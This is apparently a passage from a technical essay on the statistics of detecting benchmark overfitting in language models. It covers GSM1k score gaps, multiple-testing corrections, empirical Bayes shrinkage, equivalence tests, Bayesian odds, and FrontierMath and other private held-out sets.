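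These results are reassuring about one cause of overfitting, repeated selection by score. They don't cover models that have trained on the answers, since Kaggle kept the labels secret. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set that will be reused in this way, which is more than seven times the size of GSM8k's test set.

### Evidence from a whole family of models

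Zhang and colleagues argue that it is hard to conclude much from a single model, but that a drop across a whole family, such as Phi or Mistral, is stronger evidence. The table gives the average gap for five families, with one standard error that assumes the models' errors are independent and another that assumes they have a correlation of 0.5. The second assumption is probably too pessimistic for families whose members differ a lot in strength.

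| Family | Models | Positive gaps | Average gap | Standard error, independent | Standard error, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xwin-Math | 3 | 3 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Phi | 6 | 6 | 3.8 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Mistral | 10 | 9 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| CodeLlama | 11 | 10 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Claude | 4 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The family argument works for Phi, whose average gap is significant under either assumption, even though no single Phi model passes Holm's test across all 63 models. Averaging reduced the part of the error that the models don't share.

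The evidence of overfitting is much weaker for Mistral. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, Mistral's average gap has a z-score of only 1.8, and nine or more positive gaps out of ten would occur 18% of the time without any overfitting, compared with 1% if the errors were independent. Mistral's average gap is also close to the 2.0-point average of the other 53 models. If the fresh problems were slightly too hard for every model, Mistral's results would look much as they do. Mistral's models may still have overfitted, since many of the others may have too, but the table gives no good reason to single them out.

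Developers usually make a chat or instruction model by training a base model further, so any overfitting in the base model can carry over to the new one. If so, Mixtral-8x22B and its Instruct version are one case of overfitting observed twice. Both observations can still support the claim that a developer's methods lead to overfitting, and the second makes the estimate slightly more precise. But the number of independent developers matters more than the number of models when the claim is that overfitting is common in the industry. Models with a common origin also tend to fail on the same problems, so their chance errors are more alike than those of unrelated models.

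Comparing families with one another avoids much of this trouble, because errors that all the models share largely cancel. Eleven families or product lines in the table have at least two models, 57 in all. The variation between their average gaps is about 5.2 times what we would expect from the variation within families (p < 0.001). Part of this comes from the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, which are mostly too strong to show much of a gap. Without those three families, the ratio is 2.8 and the p-value is about 0.02. So there is some evidence that families differ, even among weaker models. This supports Zhang and colleagues' general approach more than their choice of Mistral as an example.

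### Pulling extreme gaps towards the average

A correction for multiple tests changes which gaps count as significant but not their estimated sizes, so Yi-6B-Chat's estimate is still 8.0 points and still inflated by the winner's curse. A hierarchical model corrects the estimates themselves. It treats the models' true gaps as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution's average and spread from the whole table.

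The 63 observed gaps have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Sampling error accounts for about 1.65 of that, so if errors are independent, the true gaps have a standard deviation τ of √(2.5² − 1.65²), or about 1.9 points. With m for the average gap, the corrected estimate is

estimate = m + w × (gap − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

The weight w is the share of the variation that reflects real differences. For Yi-6B-Chat, w is 0.49, so the model's adjusted estimate is about half as far from the average as its original estimate.

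| Model | Observed gap | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 8.0 | 5.0 | 2.3 to 7.6 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 7.2 | 5.0 | 2.6 to 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 1.4 to 6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.6 | −1.1 to 2.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −3.8 | −1.5 | −3.8 to 0.9 |

Yi-6B-Chat and Math-Shepherd now have equal estimated gaps, because Math-Shepherd's gap has a smaller standard error and so changes less. No model still has an estimated gap of 8 points, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's interval includes zero.

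These numbers assume independent errors. Shared errors move the whole table up or down without adding to the spread, so more of the observed spread must be real. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, Yi-6B-Chat's estimate is about 6.4 points, but the average used to compute it is uncertain by ±1.2 points, which the intervals above leave out.

GPT-4o's estimate shows another weakness. The model pulls it up towards an average that consists mostly of weaker models. Adding a level for families gives each model a more suitable comparison:

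gap = overall average + family effect + model effect + chance error

The estimate for a family uses the same formula as before, but the weight on the family's own average grows with the number of models. If τ_f² is the variance between families' true averages, v the variance of the observed gaps within a family and k the number of models, the weight is τ_f² / (τ_f² + v/k). The GSM1k table gives roughly 2.6 for τ_f² and 3.1 for v. Yi has two models, and its average falls from 5.8 points to 4.3. Phi has six, and its average falls only from 3.8 to 3.5. Claude's rises from −0.8 to −0.2, and Mistral's stays at about 2.3. With only 11 families, the estimate of τ_f² is rough.

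*SOTA or Luck?* mentions both this approach, often called empirical Bayes, and selective inference, which calculates a winner's interval given that it won. It notes that empirical Bayes often assumes a particular shape for the distribution of true values, while selective inference needs a new derivation for each selection method. Empirical Bayes is far easier to use for a table of gaps.

### Recommendations for comparing several models

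Most recent work on this problem compares models with one another on a single test set, but much of the advice also applies to gaps. Mandujano Reyes recommends starting with one overall statistical test of whether the models differ, and comparing individual pairs only if that test finds a difference, with a correction such as Holm's. He tried this on six models that answered the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The overall test was significant, and of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly before correction and three afterwards.

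The overall test for gaps divides each gap's squared distance from the weighted average by its squared standard error, then adds these up. The total for GSM1k is about 140, leaving out the two models that solve less than 4% of the problems. Chance alone would give about 60 if the errors were independent, and less if they were shared. The true gaps therefore differ between models, however uncertain their average is.

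Kotawala recommends publishing a resolution ratio with each difference between models. The ratio is the number of items in the test divided by the number needed to detect a difference of that size with 80% power. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine differences between neighbours have a ratio below 1. The count rises to six when he allows for the grouping of questions by subject. As he acknowledges, the ratio for a single comparison is only another way of writing the z-score, but readers can see from it how much larger the test should have been.

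Researchers who have every model's result on every item can account for the shared errors by resampling the items of each set many times, using the same resample for all models. For each resample, they recalculate all the gaps and record the largest change in any model's gap, measured in standard errors. The value that this maximum exceeds in only 5% of resamples replaces Bonferroni's cutoff of 3.36. The new cutoff is lower when the models make similar mistakes, so the test keeps more of its power and still controls the family-wise error rate.

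## When a gap is evidence of overfitting, and when no gap is evidence of none

A gap can be statistically significant when each source of error is considered alone but not when all of them are combined. Suppose a model scores 80% on a public set of 1,319 items and 74% on 500 fresh ones, with one answer per item. The usual formula gives the 6-point gap a standard error of 2.25 points and a z-score of 2.7, so a researcher who stopped there would report a significant drop (p = 0.008).

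Now suppose that 25 writers contributed 20 fresh items each, and that a model's results on two items by the same writer have a correlation of 0.05. Grouping then multiplies the variance of the fresh score by 1.95, a factor called the design effect, and the z-score falls to 2.0.

The fresh items may also be slightly harder or easier than the public ones. If the researcher's best guess is no mismatch, but with a standard deviation of 1.5 points around that guess, its variance adds to the rest. In squared percentage points, the public score contributes 1.21, the fresh score 3.85 and the mismatch 2.25:

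standard error = √( 1.21 + 1.95 × 3.85 + 2.25 ) = 3.3 points

| Errors included | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap | z-score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of items and answers | 2.25 | 1.6 to 10.4 | 2.7 | 0.008 |
| The same, with items grouped by writer | 2.95 | 0.2 to 11.8 | 2.0 | 0.04 |
| The same, with uncertain difficulty | 3.31 | −0.5 to 12.5 | 1.8 | 0.07 |

The best estimate is 6 points in every row. Only the claim that it can't be zero has weakened.

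If only one model is tested, its gap must reach 6.5 points to be significant with all these errors included. If it is one of 20, a Bonferroni correction raises the required z-score to 3.02 and the required gap to about 10 points. No model on GSM1k had a gap that large. A survey of 20 models with 500 fresh items therefore has little chance of showing that any individual model overfits, though it might still find a pattern across the group.

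### Varying the assumptions

The uncertainty in difficulty and the correlation between items by the same writer are guesses in this example. The table gives the z-score of the 6-point gap for other values.

| Correlation within writers | No uncertainty in difficulty | 1.5 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.02 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.10 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

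If the uncertainty in difficulty is 3 points, the gap isn't significant even if all the items are independent. If there is no uncertainty in difficulty, the gap stays significant up to a correlation between items of about 0.06. So the conclusion depends on two quantities that few developers of fresh sets measure.

The table assumes the mismatch is equally likely to go either way. If a trial with reference models showed that the fresh items were 1.5 points harder, the researcher should subtract that from the gap, leaving 4.5 points to explain. The example also treats the public items as independent, but this matters less, because a design effect of 1.5 for the public set would lower the final z-score only from 1.81 to 1.76.

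If the gap stayed at 6 points, doubling the fresh set to 1,000 items by the same 25 writers would raise the z-score from 1.8 to 2.0. Spreading the original 500 items over 100 writers would raise it to 2.1. Sampling four answers per item on both sets would raise it to about 2.0, if the model nearly always solves many of the items and almost never solves many others.

### Why a non-significant gap is not evidence of no overfitting

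GPT-4o's gap on GSM1k is 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 2.2. Claude 3 Haiku's is 0.9 points, with an interval from −2.3 to 4.1. Neither gap is significant, but a model may have overfitted even if its gap isn't significant. GPT-4o's interval excludes a gap of 3 points, while Haiku's includes a gap of 4 points, which is larger than the average gap of the Phi family.

A significance test assumes there is no gap. Results from a small or noisy set of items rarely provide enough evidence to reject that assumption, so a researcher who wanted to clear a model of overfitting could do it by writing fewer items.

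An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption and so "shifts the burden of proof" (*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, 2026). The researcher first chooses a margin M, the smallest gap that would matter, and assumes that the true gap is at least that large in one direction or the other. The researcher concludes that the gap is smaller than M only if the data give strong enough evidence against that assumption.

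The standard version consists of two one-sided tests, often abbreviated TOST. The researcher concludes that the gap lies within ±M if both of these hold:

(M − gap) / standard error > 1.645

(M + gap) / standard error > 1.645

This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −M and M. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because, as Kaplan explains, each side is a separate test at the 5% level.

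With a margin of 2 points, GPT-4o passes, with ratios of 1.77 and 2.16. Haiku fails because its first ratio is only 0.67. It would pass with a margin of 3.7 points, since its 90% interval, from −1.8 to 3.6, lies within that margin.

For a claim about overfitting, only the first inequality is needed, because overfitting can't make a gap negative. By that standard, and with a margin of 3 points, the 63 models on GSM1k divide as follows:

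| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Significant positive gap (two-sided test) | 17 |
| Gap shown to be below 3 points | 17 |
| Neither | 29 |

Nearly half the models therefore belong in neither group. Of the 17 that pass, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-12B pass mainly because they solve under 4% of the problems, so their accuracy can barely fall. With a margin of 5 points, 38 models pass.

Difficulty mismatch also weakens claims of little or no overfitting, because slightly easier fresh items can hide it. An uncertainty of 1.5 points for a model at 80% corresponds to about 0.6 points for a model at 93%, because accuracy near 100% changes less for the same change in difficulty. Including this uncertainty raises the upper limit on overfitting from 1.9 to 2.2 points for GPT-4o, which then fails the 2-point test, and from 3.6 to 4.7 points for Haiku.

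### Choosing the margin

The result depends heavily on the margin, and recent papers choose it differently. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because this is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. That rule doesn't work for right-or-wrong items. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard deviation of a single result is 40 points, so the margin would be 8 points, as large as the largest gap on GSM1k.

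*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points to compare eight top-scoring models, because the next tier of models was 30 to 48 points away. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, allows a difference of 10 points between the two languages, because its difficulty levels have the same tolerance. Twelve models passed, although four of them had a statistically significant difference of up to 4.8 points. This is possible because, with enough items, a test can show that a difference is real and also that it is smaller than the margin. But 4.8 points would be a serious amount of overfitting, so NOLLI's margin would be far too wide for a fresh-item test.

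It is better to base the margin on the decision that depends on the score. If a buyer is choosing between two models whose public scores differ by 3 points, 3 points of overfitting in the leader would erase its lead, so the margin has to be smaller than 3 points. For strong models, it also helps to compare the margin with the error rate. GPT-4o fails 6.9% of GSM8k. If 2 points of its score came from overfitting, its true failure rate would be 8.9%, or 29% more errors than the public score suggests, which may be too much to call negligible.

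The researcher should fix the margin before seeing the results, since almost any model passes if the margin is wide enough. The translation paper and *Response drift across frontier large language models* also report results for other margins. Kaplan's approach of reporting the narrowest range that the data support avoids the problem, because readers can apply their own margins.

### How many items an equivalence test needs

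Showing that a gap is small takes about as much data as finding one. If the true gap is exactly zero, a two-sided equivalence test has 80% power when the margin is 2.93 standard errors. For a model that scores 80% on both GSM8k and GSM1k, that margin is 4.7 points. For the one-sided version, the margin is 2.49 standard errors, or 4.0 points.

Ruling out a gap larger than 2 points is not feasible for most models. For a model that scores 80%, it would take two sets of about 6,850 items each. GSM8k has only 1,319 test problems, so the error in the public score is too large for a two-sided test at this margin, however many fresh items are used, unless the model scores above about 93%.

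These figures assume a true gap of zero. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which calculates sample sizes for showing that a compressed model performs like the original, notes that the number of items needed grows without limit as the true difference approaches the margin. If the true gap is 1 point and the margin is 2, the number needed rises from 6,850 to nearly 20,000.

Compressed models are easier to test because both versions answer the same items, so the error depends only on how often their results differ. If they differ on 10% of items, about 2,100 items are enough for a 2-point margin.

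*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) sensibly matches its tests to its sample sizes. It tests for equivalence within 2 points on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, but reports only significance tests on a separate set of 77, which is too small to show equivalence within 2 points. Even 1,037 questions are enough only if the two conditions being compared give different results on fewer than about 5% of them.

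### A Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model overfitted, which neither kind of test does. It also requires us to assume how likely overfitting was before the test and how large it would be if present.

Return to the model with a 6-point gap and a standard error of 3.3 points. Suppose the researcher thinks beforehand that the model has a 30% chance of having overfitted, which is close to the share of GSM1k models with a significant positive gap (17 of 63). Suppose also that overfitting, if present, is worth 5 points. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observed gap is with 5 points of overfitting than with none:

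likelihood ratio = exp( (6² − (6 − 5)²) / (2 × 3.31²) ) = exp(1.6) = 4.9

The prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 4.9 gives odds of 2.1, which is a probability of 68%. A researcher using the 5% threshold would report no significant gap for the same model.

The 68% depends on the inputs. With a prior of 10% it would be 35%, and with 50% it would be 83%. If overfitting could be anything from 0 to 10 points with equal probability, the likelihood ratio would be 3.6 and the probability 61%. Leaving out sources of error changes the odds more than any of these choices. With the first standard error of 2.25 points, the likelihood ratio would be 32 and the probability 93%.

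The calculation also works for small gaps. If we keep the 30% prior and ignore difficulty mismatch, Claude 3 Haiku's gap of 0.9 points lowers the probability of 3 points of overfitting only to 18%, while GPT-4o's gap of 0.2 points lowers it to 1%. Even GPT-4o's result is weak evidence against 1 point of overfitting, lowering its probability only from 30% to 24%.

### Fixed thresholds compared with probabilities

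The main argument for a fixed threshold is that it limits false alarms without requiring agreement on a prior. A developer might put the chance of overfitting in its own model at 2% and a critic might put it at 70%, but both can accept in advance a test that wrongly flags 5% of models that haven't overfit. The threshold also leaves the researcher less room to make adjustments afterwards, if they fixed the analysis beforehand.

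A significance threshold puts z-scores of 1.9 and 2.0 in different categories, though they are nearly equal evidence, and a result at the threshold is weaker evidence than many readers assume. A z-score of 1.96 can multiply the odds of overfitting by at most exp(1.96²/2), or about 6.8, whatever size of overfitting the researcher hypothesizes. If overfitting had a prior probability of 10%, a result that just reaches significance would still leave it less likely than not.

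The Bayesian reading makes better use of what people already know, such as how often models of a certain kind overfit. It also lets a researcher combine several independent pieces of evidence by multiplying their likelihood ratios. But people can dispute the prior and the assumed effect size, and a motivated analyst can choose both after seeing the gap.

Whether to use a probability or a significance threshold depends on how the result will be used. Someone choosing a model has to act either way, so a 68% chance that the public score is inflated is useful to know even though the gap isn't significant. For a public accusation against a developer, a strict threshold is fairer, because the developer can check the result without accepting anyone's prior. If a report gives the gap and a standard error that includes all sources of error, readers can quickly calculate either one.

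### Evidence from the text of the test items

A gap is more convincing when a different kind of measurement supports it. Zhang and colleagues looked for such support in the probability that models assign to the text of GSM8k's test problems, since models tend to assign higher probability to familiar text. They divided each model's total log-probability for the text by the number of characters, so that they could compare models that split words differently.

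Models with higher values tended to have larger gaps. The body of the paper reports a correlation of 0.36 between the models' ranks on the two measures (Spearman, p = 0.03). The abstract instead gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would account for 36% of the variation in ranks rather than 13%.

The other figures suggest that 0.36 is the correlation itself, not its square. A correlation of 0.36 has a p-value of 0.03 with about 36 models. If the correlation were 0.6, the square root of 0.36, that p-value would imply only about 13 models, but the results table contains more than 40 open models. The paper also reports a Kendall correlation, another measure of how well two rankings agree, of 0.29, which usually corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.4.

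With 36 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.04 to 0.6, and it should be wider because many of the models are related. Chance error in the gaps also makes any real correlation look weaker. If a little over half the variation in the gaps is real, as the spread of the GSM1k table suggests, the correlation with the true gaps would be nearer 0.5.

The correlation complements the gaps well because an overall difference in difficulty can't easily explain it. Such a difference would move the gaps of similar models together, whatever they had memorised. But weak models could produce a correlation without any memorisation. A model that solves 3% of the problems can't have a large gap, and it probably also assigns the text a lower probability than a better model does. Comparing each model's log-probability on GSM8k with its log-probability on GSM1k would remove much of this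 effect, since general skill at predicting word problems would raise both.

The measure is also of little use for judging any one model. Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest log-probability of the models compared and its Instruct version had the highest, yet their gaps were 2.0 and 2.6 points. Further training evidently changed how predictable the text was but had little effect on the gap. The correlation therefore supports Zhang and colleagues' cautious conclusion that partial memorisation explains some of the overfitting, but it adds little evidence that any particular model is overfitted.

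A second fresh set can give better evidence about a single model. Mistral-7B-v0.1 has a non-significant gap of 2.7 points on GSM1k, with an interval from −1.1 to 6.5. Dekoninck and colleagues used their own fresh set and found the 8.3-point effect described earlier, with a lower limit of 4.5. Their test can use any margin as its starting assumption, so this result shows an effect of more than 4 points, not just more than zero. The two estimates are compatible given their errors, and it would have been too hasty to conclude from the GSM1k result alone that the model was not overfitted.

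### FrontierMath's held-out problems

A recent comparison with published item counts comes from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to part of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro separately for the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and for those whose solutions Epoch AI holds out.

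| Problems | Solutions shared with OpenAI | Held out | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 | 10 | −5 to 25 |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 | −30 | −57 to −3 |

Epoch AI says neither difference is statistically significant. For Tiers 1–3, the standard error is 7.5 points and the z-score is 1.3. With only 53 held-out problems, the true gap would have to be about 21 points for an 80% chance of detection, so the result does not rule out overfitting. It is also only weak evidence of overfitting, because a z-score of 1.3 can multiply the odds by at most 2.4, which would raise a 30% prior to about 51%.

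The Tier 4 interval in the table excludes zero, but it relies on a normal approximation that is poor for sets of 28 and 20 items. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.07, which agrees with Epoch AI. Overfitting also can't produce a gap in this direction.

Averaging the two gaps, with more weight on the more precise one, gives 0.9 points, with an interval from about −12 to 14. But the two gaps differ by 40 points, or roughly 2.5 standard errors, and overfitting alone can't explain that difference. The held-out problems may be easier than the shared ones in Tier 4, or harder in Tiers 1–3.

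An earlier result is consistent with Tier 4's held-out set being easier. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 problems in at least one of two runs. Five of the eight were among the 20 held-out problems, so it solved 25% of those and 11% of the others. The difference is well within chance (p = 0.25 by Fisher's test), and the two results aren't independent because both models answered the same problems.

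Other developers' models would make good references. OpenAI's access is exclusive, so a model from Anthropic or Google could not have trained on the shared solutions through that route. If such models also did 30 points better on the held-out part of Tier 4, a difference between the two sets of problems would be the likely cause. If they did equally well on both parts of Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro's 10-point gap would look more suspicious.

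The comparison has two other limits. OpenAI has the statements of all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and lacks only the solutions to the held-out ones, so any benefit from having seen the questions would raise both scores. The GPT-5.4 scores also come from an older version of the benchmark with an unreliable answer key. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If the errors were more common in one part than in the other, they would have produced a gap even without overfitting.

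### Private sets with a correlation or a clean baseline

Some developers publish one part of a benchmark and keep another private so that later researchers can check for overfitting. *GreekMMLU* (2026), a test of general knowledge in Greek, reports correlations of 0.99 or higher between models' scores on the two parts in nearly every subject area. It concludes that the private part is a robust and contamination-resistant basis for a leaderboard.

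A correlation can't support a claim about gaps. If every model scored exactly 5 points lower on the private part, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. It is also bound to be high when the models range from weak to strong, because weak models do badly on both parts. The tiny p-values printed beside the correlations come from testing whether the two scores are unrelated, and there was no reason to expect that they were. Reporting the average gap with its confidence interval would have addressed the claim directly.

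In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) present a Meta benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, split into 615 public and 205 private problems to check for contamination. They kept all 820 private until they had tested the models in the paper, so none of those models could have trained on them. Any difference between a model's scores on the two parts must therefore come from chance or from one part being harder than the other.

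This lets the 22 models in the study serve as reference models for later ones without assuming that those 22 are clean, which was not possible with GSM1k.

But the private part is small. For a model that averages 50%, the standard error of the gap is up to 4.0 points, and the minimum detectable gap is up to 11 points. GIM gives partial credit and averages five answers per problem, which reduces the variation between problems. If the standard deviation between problems is 35 points, the minimum detectable gap is about 8 points. Subtracting the average gap of many clean models of similar strength would lower it to about 5.6 points, if models' results on a problem have a correlation of 0.5.

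The intervals published with GIM scores may be too narrow for estimating overfitting. Five language models judge the same answers, but Patel and colleagues' formula for the standard error treats every combination of problem and judge as a separate observation. When an answer is unusually good or bad for the model being tested, most of the judges' marks will reflect that, so the marks are grouped like items by one writer. If the unexplained parts of the marks have a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8, or 4.2, and the intervals should be about twice as wide. A gap between the public and private parts that appeared to be 3 standard errors would then be about 1.5.
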